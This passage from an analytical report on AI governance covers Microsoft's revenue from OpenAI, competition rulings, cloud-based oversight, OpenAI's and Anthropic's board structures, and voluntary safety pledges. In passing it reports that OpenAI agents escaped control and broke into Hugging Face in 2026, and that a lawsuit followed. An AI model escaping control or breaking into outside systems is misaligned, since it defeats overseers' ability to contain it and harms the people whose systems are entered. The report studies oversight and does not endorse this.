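| 30 June 2026 | about 25% | $24.1 billion in the year | $6.0 billion |
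| 30 September 2026 | 24% | $10 billion in the quarter | $7.2 billion |

The $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's reported annual revenue of more than $331 billion. The $10 billion was almost 11% of its revenue for the quarter. By June, Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI. Its revenue from OpenAI in one year was about twice that investment. Much of that revenue pays for running data centres, so it is not all profit.

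Microsoft's finances make it look more like a supplier with one very large customer than an overseer. Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump* reports that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future business that Microsoft had under contract at the end of 2025. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI brings in most of Microsoft's AI revenue. If OpenAI stopped training for a long time, Microsoft would probably sell it less computing power, unless OpenAI had agreed to pay for the capacity anyway.

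The revenue share creates a similar interest. Press reports put it at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. At that rate, a delay that cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales would cost Microsoft $200 million, not counting any cloud services. The April cap on these payments may weaken that interest. If OpenAI's payments would reach the cap before 2030 even with a delay, the delay would only postpone some of Microsoft's income. Outsiders cannot tell how strong the incentive is, because the companies have not published the cap and Microsoft does not disclose how much of its OpenAI revenue comes from the revenue share and how much from cloud services.

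### Anthropic's several partners

Anthropic has spread its dependence over more companies. By January 2025, Amazon had announced investments of $8 billion in Anthropic, twice what it first promised, and Google had announced about $2.55 billion. Amazon had also become Anthropic's "primary training partner", and Anthropic was helping to develop Amazon's Trainium chips. In November 2025, Microsoft, which has also invested in OpenAI, announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, as Storyboard18 reports.

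Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate to Anthropic. This protects its safety decisions from a partner that wants to move faster, but it also means that no single partner could make Anthropic stop. All of the investors want it to grow, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build competing models. Adding partners has not made Anthropic or OpenAI independent in the ordinary sense. Both have taken on larger spending commitments, which they can meet only by selling more.

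### What competition authorities decided

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined these partnerships more closely than any other regulator outside the United States. Under British law, it can investigate a deal as a merger only if the deal passes two tests. First, one company must gain at least "material influence" over another, meaning that it can affect the other's policy without controlling it. A company that already has material influence can meet this test again by gaining actual control. Second, the deal must be big enough, which at the time of the Anthropic inquiries meant that the target had more than £70 million in UK turnover, or that the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK. If a deal passes both tests, the CMA then assesses whether it would substantially reduce competition.

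| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | Counted as a merger, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, September 2024 | Too small under both the turnover test and the share test |
| Google and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
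| Microsoft and OpenAI | No jurisdiction, March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not moved up to control |

The grounds for treating a deal as a merger were strongest in the Inflection case, although Microsoft never bought the company. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. Inflection's chief executive, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI. The CMA treated the transfer of a team and its know-how as a merger, so companies can't avoid merger review just by hiring a team instead of buying the company.

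The CMA said that its decision on OpenAI did not clear the company's partnership with Microsoft of competition concerns. It found that Microsoft did have influence over OpenAI, but had acquired it in 2019, when OpenAI was a small laboratory and nobody asked for a review. Merger law applies to a change in control at a particular moment, but Microsoft's influence grew through a series of contracts.

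The European Commission reached a similar result. In January 2024 it began checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment as a merger, and in June it concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. It then asked for information about the deal's exclusivity terms, which fall under different rules. The French competition authority opened an inquiry into the generative AI market in February 2024.

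In the United States, the FTC's study led to no immediate action. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) treated the study and the two commissioners' statements as signs of future enforcement, because those commissioners would soon be in the majority. By August, the law firm Troutman (2025) considered the study's significance uncertain because the Trump administration was prioritizing AI innovation. The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI companies concerns safety.

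None of these merger tests covers whether a deal makes AI more dangerous. A partnership could weaken a developer's board without reducing competition. A merger that removed a reckless competitor might improve safety but break competition law.

### Loosening the ties

Stricter merger control would let authorities review partnerships and mass hirings before they take effect. There is a good case for it, since companies have often grown without review. In a 2021 study, the FTC found that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made 616 deals over about a decade that they did not have to report. Of these, 94 were above the usual size threshold but were exempt or did not meet other reporting conditions. A new rule could require companies to notify authorities whenever a cloud company gains board rights, advance notice of decisions or exclusive supply, whatever the size of its stake.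 The main drawback is delay for young companies that need money quickly and have few places to get it.

Governments could go further and separate cloud businesses from businesses that build models. This would remove the conflict of interest, because a cloud company without its own models would have no use for a customer's training methods and no laboratory of its own to favour when chips are scarce. But it would break up Google, which pays for DeepMind's research largely from its other income. An independent DeepMind would have to raise enormous sums, as OpenAI does, and would face the same pressure to sell.

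A milder version would keep the companies whole but bar staff who serve an outside developer from sharing its secrets with the company's own model team. FTC staff listed as an open question how cloud companies share information between their cloud, investment and AI divisions. Nobody can judge whether such a barrier would work without knowing how freely that information moves now.

Non-discrimination duties would require cloud companies to offer computing power to all developers on comparable terms. FTC staff found a 2023 document in which one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. Cloud companies can fairly reply that a customer who commits to years of spending has earned a discount. The duty could also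 weaken oversight, because a cloud company that must serve everyone may be unable to turn away a developer that ignores safety. The law would need an exception for such cases, which a cloud company could misuse against a competitor.

Public computing avoids most of these disputes because it adds capacity without changing anyone's contract. It is unlikely to produce a new frontier developer, given that OpenAI alone paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in a year. But universities and independent testers need far less computing power. If a developer gave them its model, they could examine it on public machines without asking the developer or its investor for computing time.

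### Using the ties

The opposite approach leaves the ties in place and gives cloud companies public duties. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that these companies secure their customers' systems, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, help enforce the rules. Money laundering rules similarly require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, even though the banks profit from those customers.

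Large training runs are hard to hide from whoever supplies the chips. Take a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice it might run at 40% of that speed. The number of chips needed for a training run of 100 days is then

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A cloud company will notice a customer who rents 29,000 chips for more than three months. It could check who the customer is, estimate the total from its billing records, and notify an authority when the total approaches a threshold. If the authority ordered a halt, the cloud company could also cut off the supply.

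In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it. Because the rule was aimed at foreign users, it would not have given the government any information about OpenAI or Anthropic.

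Requiring cloud suppliers to report on their customers would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but miss their largest competitors, Google, Meta and xAI, which train models in their own data centres. Lawmakers could close this gap by placing the duty on whoever operates a large data centre, including operators who use it themselves. Companies such as Google would then report on themselves, so inspectors would have to check their figures.

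Conflicts of interest also arise when the supplier and the developer are separate companies. Microsoft would have to report on a customer that brings in about a tenth of its revenue. Banks have the same incentive to stay silent about their customers, and regulators usually respond by setting the fine for silence higher than the profit from it. This works better for facts that inspectors can check later, such as chip-hours, than for judgements about whether a model is dangerous.

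Cloud companies can count the chips and hours a developer uses, but they cannot easily tell what its model will be able to do. A developer can also split its work among several suppliers, and OpenAI can do this more easily now that it has been free to use other clouds since April 2026. An authority that received reports from every supplier could add up the totals, but no single cloud company could. If Google and Microsoft had to ask customers about their training runs, they would also learn more about their competitors. They should send these reports only to the authority and keep them away from their own model teams.

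Regulators could limit a cloud company's ties to an AI developer and still use the company for oversight. Most of the company's conflicts of interest come from shares, revenue links and access to the developer's methods. Its value for oversight comes mainly from supplying computing power. A cloud company that only sold computing power could still count chips and obey an order to stop, and it would have less reason to protect the developer. A sensible reform would therefore cut the financial and technical ties first, then attach reporting duties to the remaining supply contract.

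### Would more independent rivals help?

Loosening the ties might create more independent developers, and having more developers usually makes disaster more likely in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. This would be a strong argument for leaving the partnerships alone if each partnership turned two competitors into one.

The FTC documents suggest that these partnerships can either reduce or increase competition. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer, so that partnership may have kept the company out of the race, at least for a while. Another company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. That partnership funded the developer while helping the company learn to compete with it. It may also have narrowed the developer's lead, and in the race model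 a smaller lead results in fewer precautions.

By 2026 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all building their own models as well as supplying other developers, so the partnerships had not much reduced the number of competitors. Cutting off a partner's access to a developer's methods would probably slow the partner's own models without adding a new competitor. Non-discrimination duties and cheap public computing carry a greater risk of adding competitors, because they help new developers reach the frontier.

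A larger number of independent companies would improve accountability in some ways. A regulator could compare companies' safety tests, and a developer would find it harder to claim that a test was impossible if a competitor had already done it. These benefits depend on outsiders being able to see the tests, and new developers have no more reason to publish them than established ones. To add competitors without intensifying the race between them, a government would need to set minimum precautions for all developers before making it easier to enter the market.

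## Can a developer's own board and legal form hold it to account?

A company's board can see documents that no outsider can, and it can dismiss the chief executive. Whether directors use these powers for the public's benefit depends partly on the company's legal form, which determines whom they must serve and who can sue them.

### Whom directors must serve

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must pursue the purpose in its charter and cannot pay profits to investors. The people it is meant to benefit usually cannot sue, so the state's attorney general acts for them. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general represents "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

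Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The board decides how much weight each one gets, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains. Courts accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have made it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares. When OpenAI's business took this form in October 2025, 2% was worth about $10 billion. The form therefore protects directors who choose caution over profit, but it rarely forces them to make that choice. Stockholders can also vote to abandon the form. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped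 that status by May 2024.

A purpose trust holds property, such as shares, to further an aim rather than to benefit particular people. It has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so the founding document has to name someone who can.

| Legal form | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Pursue the charitable purpose | Mainly the attorney general |
| Public benefit corporation | Balance profit, people affected and a stated benefit | Stockholders with a large enough stake |
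| Purpose trust | Pursue the trust's aim | Whoever the trust document names |

Whatever its legal form, a developer needs money, staff and chips, and the people who supply them can pressure its board. In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more ordinary for-profit business. The nonprofit's directors could lawfully have refused the change, but OpenAI would then have owed the investors that money.

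### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members voted for the dismissal: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two members were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. The four had a clear legal right to act, and OpenAI's investors could not vote to remove them.

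Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake because they hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director to stay on.

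OpenAI's board controlled a legal entity, but the staff who made it valuable could leave for Microsoft and continue their work there. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit's directors can lawfully take that view, but destroying OpenAI would probably have moved the same researchers to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say, and so defeated the board's purpose.

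Another view is that the board had enough power but used it badly. It gave staff almost no explanation and had no permanent successor ready. Its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, was soon trying to bring Altman back. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but too hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

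Toner defended the board in a 2024 interview. She said that Altman had withheld information for years, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that the directors kept their plan secret because he would have worked to stop it.

Both explanations are probably partly right. If the board had given detailed reasons on the first day, it might have kept the support of some employees. But employees would still have had shares to sell and somewhere else to work, so a well-run dismissal could also have failed. WilmerHale's conclusions also deserve some caution, because the board that was its client owed its position to Altman's return, and OpenAI published only a summary.

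### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed the company to change it. In October 2025 they accepted a version in which the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits.

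Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors as long as it keeps its special Class N shares. It can also remove directors, although the memorandum does not make that power exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's approval to change the stated mission or sell material assets. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares, but it must notify California at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control. This notice gives the attorney general time to seek a court order, but not a veto.

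On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the usual balancing rule, but its reach depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Under the memorandum, these include every decision by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A launch date or a research budget can also affect safety, and OpenAI has not publicly explained where it draws the line, according to *Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring.

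The committee can require precautions and stop a release, even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its members. Courts in San Francisco can settle disputes over the memorandum, but only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to it, so outsiders who think OpenAI has broken it have to persuade the attorney general to act.

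### A year under the new rules

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee. Still, delaying a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive and gives employees little reason to resign, so a committee can do it repeatedly. The committee may be more effective in this respect than the 2023 board was.

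However, the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them supervise the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee can only stop dangers it is told about, and outsiders do not know whether it had heard of earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents before July 2026, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

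A dispute in October 2026 made this dependence more worrying. Three dismissed safety researchers wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board members and the committee, among others, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety concerns. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a committee with its own investigators could find out, and staff might then be more willing to approach it.

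### Paul Christiano and the overlapping boards

The attorneys general also wanted a second director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation's board within a year. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, but will stay out of its model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) notes criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. His recusal reduces that conflict, but the government loses his help with evaluations.

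The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's wording is less clear. Under its memorandum, at least one more "current" director will serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI's *Our structure* said a second director would "transition" to this role. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a member of both boards should have left the company's board. If it means anyone serving at the deadline, Christiano qualifies.

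The difference matters because adding a new director leaves the existing overlap in place. After the recapitalisation, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI added two more people to both boards in July 2026, and the figure is now nine of 11. OpenAI says shared directors avoid "fragmented governance", and they bring the Foundation detailed knowledge of the business. But if the company's board makes a bad decision, most of the Foundation's directors will have taken part in it. When the deal was signed, OpenAI did not respond to questions about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

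The Foundation also has a financial reason to want the company to grow. Its shares were worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price would have cost it more than 300 times what it gave away. It has since pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That pledge makes its charitable work more dependent on the company's value.

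### The critics' report card

A year after the deal, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its strongest evidence concerns directors' outside investments. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI. These interests do not prove that anyone acted improperly, because a director with a conflict can stay out of the decision. But the memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its own directors are independent.

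The report card is weaker on safety. It states as fact that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported this, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The report card also says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, but the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so this change did not release directors from their duties.

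The company's own records would allow a more useful assessment. The memorandum requires OpenAI to report publicly on progress toward its mission at least once a year, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. It is not clear whether OpenAI has published one. The memorandum does not require the report to cover the safety committee's decisions, so OpenAI could comply by describing its products and charitable work. California's attorney general can press for more at his regular meetings with the company. He has also shown that he will take it to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over agents that escaped control.

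### Anthropic's trust and Google's subsidiary

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has tried to separate the people who choose directors from the directors. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds special shares that let it elect some of Anthropic's directors, starting with one and rising to a majority within about four years. The trust chose the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who included Christiano, but trustees elect their own successors.

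OpenAI's Foundation can appoint every director of its company, but has mostly appointed its own members. Anthropic's trustees have less formal power but are more independent of the business. They cannot order a release stopped, so if they object to a model, they have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they elected, and the model could be released before they succeed. The directors they elect must also balance safety against profit, whereas OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider profit on safety matters.

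Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic defended this as a precaution in case an untested design went wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The company and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, but the public cannot. If the trustees and the investors agreed to neglect the trust's purpose, probably nobody else could stop them.

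Anthropic's trust has not faced a public conflict like the one at OpenAI in 2023. The company's earlier safety policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, yet the company dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. The trustees either accepted the change or could not prevent it.

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. As a subsidiary, it answers to Alphabet's board, whose members owe their duties to Alphabet and its stockholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a majority of the votes, so other investors cannot replace the board without their support. DeepMind has internal safety councils, one of them led by Legg, but employees run them and Alphabet can overrule them. Alphabet's wealth gives its board more freedom to delay a model than OpenAI's directors have, but the board has no legal duty to put safety first.

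### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor could hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He claimed that the company had breached a charitable trust and that its leaders had enriched themselves unjustly. He lost because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as Fortune (2026) reports. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict. The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, so they did not rule on OpenAI's conduct. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes.

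The rest of the case continues. Musk and xAI argue that the arrangements between OpenAI and Microsoft unlawfully restrict competition. The judge expressed doubts about these claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments and appointed a mediator in July. Musk asked her to let him appeal the charity claims before the whole case ends. Mondaq reports no ruling on that request.

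A deadline for filing a lawsuit works well for a single broken promise, but OpenAI changed over many years. It created its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk first sued in 2024. A donor may have little evidence early on that a charity has abandoned its purpose, but may lose the right to sue by waiting. The British merger authority faced a similar problem when it found that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI dated back to 2019.

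Musk also owns a competitor, so he was an awkward person to represent the public. But charity law lets few other private people sue. An attorney general has a better claim to act for the public, and the conditions agreed in 2025 suggest that an attorney general who negotiates before a restructuring can achieve more than a donor who sues afterwards.

### What a stock market listing changes

In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, the third of three AI companies to do so, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for years. A listing would not necessarily end the Foundation's control, because the company generally needs the Foundation's approval to create new shares that can vote on directors. But the Foundation could give that approval, and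 Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

Listed American companies must publish audited accounts, describe their main risks and disclose significant deals in which directors or executives have a personal interest. Investors in a listed developer would therefore learn about contracts like the one with Cerebras without waiting for a lawsuit. But many disclosure rules cover only information that a reasonable investor would consider important. A developer might not have to disclose a model's brief escape that cost the company nothing, even if it revealed a serious danger to the public.

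Stockholders can also sue a company that misleads them. In March 2026 a jury found that Musk had misled Twitter's investors before he bought the company, a verdict he has appealed. Twitter's shares had fallen 9.7% on the day of one of his posts, and the stockholders' lawyer estimates the potential liability at $2.6 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). An AI developer that exaggerated its safety testing could face a similar claim if its shares fell when investors learned the truth. But these suits punish false statements rather than dangerous models, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to say less about safety.

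Stockholders can also sue directors for failing to monitor serious risks. They usually have to show that the directors did not even try in good faith, which is difficult, but some of these suits still lead to reforms. In 2025 Alphabet settled one such suit over its antitrust troubles by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee to oversee it.

Listing a public benefit corporation also makes it far easier for stockholders to sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit. Once the company is listed, they need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At OpenAI's 2025 valuation, that would cut the minimum stake from about $10 billion to $2 million, which a pension fund or a group of activists could afford. An investor who wanted faster growth could also sue, arguing that the directors had been too cautious. On safety,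 OpenAI's directors could reply that their charter forbids them to consider profit, whereas Anthropic's directors, if their company listed, would have to show that they had weighed profit.

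## What have voluntary commitments achieved?

Company law sets no rules for testing an AI model or withholding it from release. Developers have mostly written those rules themselves, in company safety frameworks and joint pledges to governments.

### How a safety framework works

With a safety framework, a developer decides what it will do about a dangerous model before a launch date makes caution expensive. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a typical one, which works roughly as follows:

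1. OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. A capability counts if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Three kinds qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. It sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make known routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open routes that did not exist before.
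3. It tests new models to see whether they have reached either level.
4. It adds safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage before any customer uses it.
5. Managers decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and then release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can still stop a release.

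OpenAI applied this process to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. By August it had preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. The 2025 framework defines the level, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

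A Critical rating therefore limited what customers could do with Astra but did not keep it off the market. OpenAI had a commercial reason to rate the model just below the Critical threshold and did not, which suggests that a threshold written in advance has some influence on a developer's decisions. However, the rating also benefited OpenAI by advertising how powerful the model was.

The weakest part of the process is judging whether safeguards are good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 12 developers had set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past them. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm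 it would accept. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI has met its own standard, though they can test whether Astra refuses a hacking request.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact sheet Biden Harris administration announces new AI actions* (2024). The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about dangers, reward people who report flaws, publish what their models can and cannot do, and guard model weights, the trained numbers that would let a thief run the model.

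The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the White House created no way to check whether companies complied. They survived the change of government, although Donald Trump's administration cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order with a voluntary framework focused on cybersecurity and national security. The law firm Skadden sees it as a continuation of the 2023 approach (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

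Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical advice on putting safety frameworks into practice and helps its members share information about risks. This can spread good methods quickly, but an association of developers is badly placed to discipline its own members.

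At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that the idea drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese companies.

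The clearest achievement of these pledges is probably that 12 companies adopted a practice that three had followed before. The promise to stop is weaker than it looks, because each company chooses the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic signed at Seoul and then dropped its own pause pledge in February 2026, and nobody had the authority to decide whether this broke the Seoul commitment.

### Scoring the promises

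Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They answered each question for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. The average score was 53%.

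Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, studied the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the AI Seoul Summit. They scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Eight companies appear in both studies:

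| Company | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | Quality of safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The columns differ so much mainly because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable public evidence that a company had taken a step, even if the company had also done things that suggested the opposite. Stelling and colleagues compared AI companies with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades.

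Companies often did best on promises they could keep with little sacrifice. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. Some of the 11 may have withheld details for security reasons, but three companies scored 67% without giving their defences away. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, is misleading because half the companies made no models that generate either and mostly got the points anyway.

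The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. This gap gives little reason to credit the Forum, because its members are mostly large companies that signed early and may have more staff to document what they do. Wang and colleagues also could not tell which steps the companies would have taken without a pledge.

The second study has its own weaknesses. SaferAI based its criteria on a proposal that some of the same researchers had written, and it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores also measure only companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether developers follow their own frameworks. When the paper appeared, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews.

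### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Musk signed for xAI, and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI. The other four were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign.

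Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. It commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as they should, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
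3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The middle layers address a real gap, since Stelling and colleagues scored seven of their 12 companies zero for internal audit. But the outside auditor only has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a duty to pause, so a developer whose weak controls worked as designed could satisfy all four and still release a dangerous model. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method.

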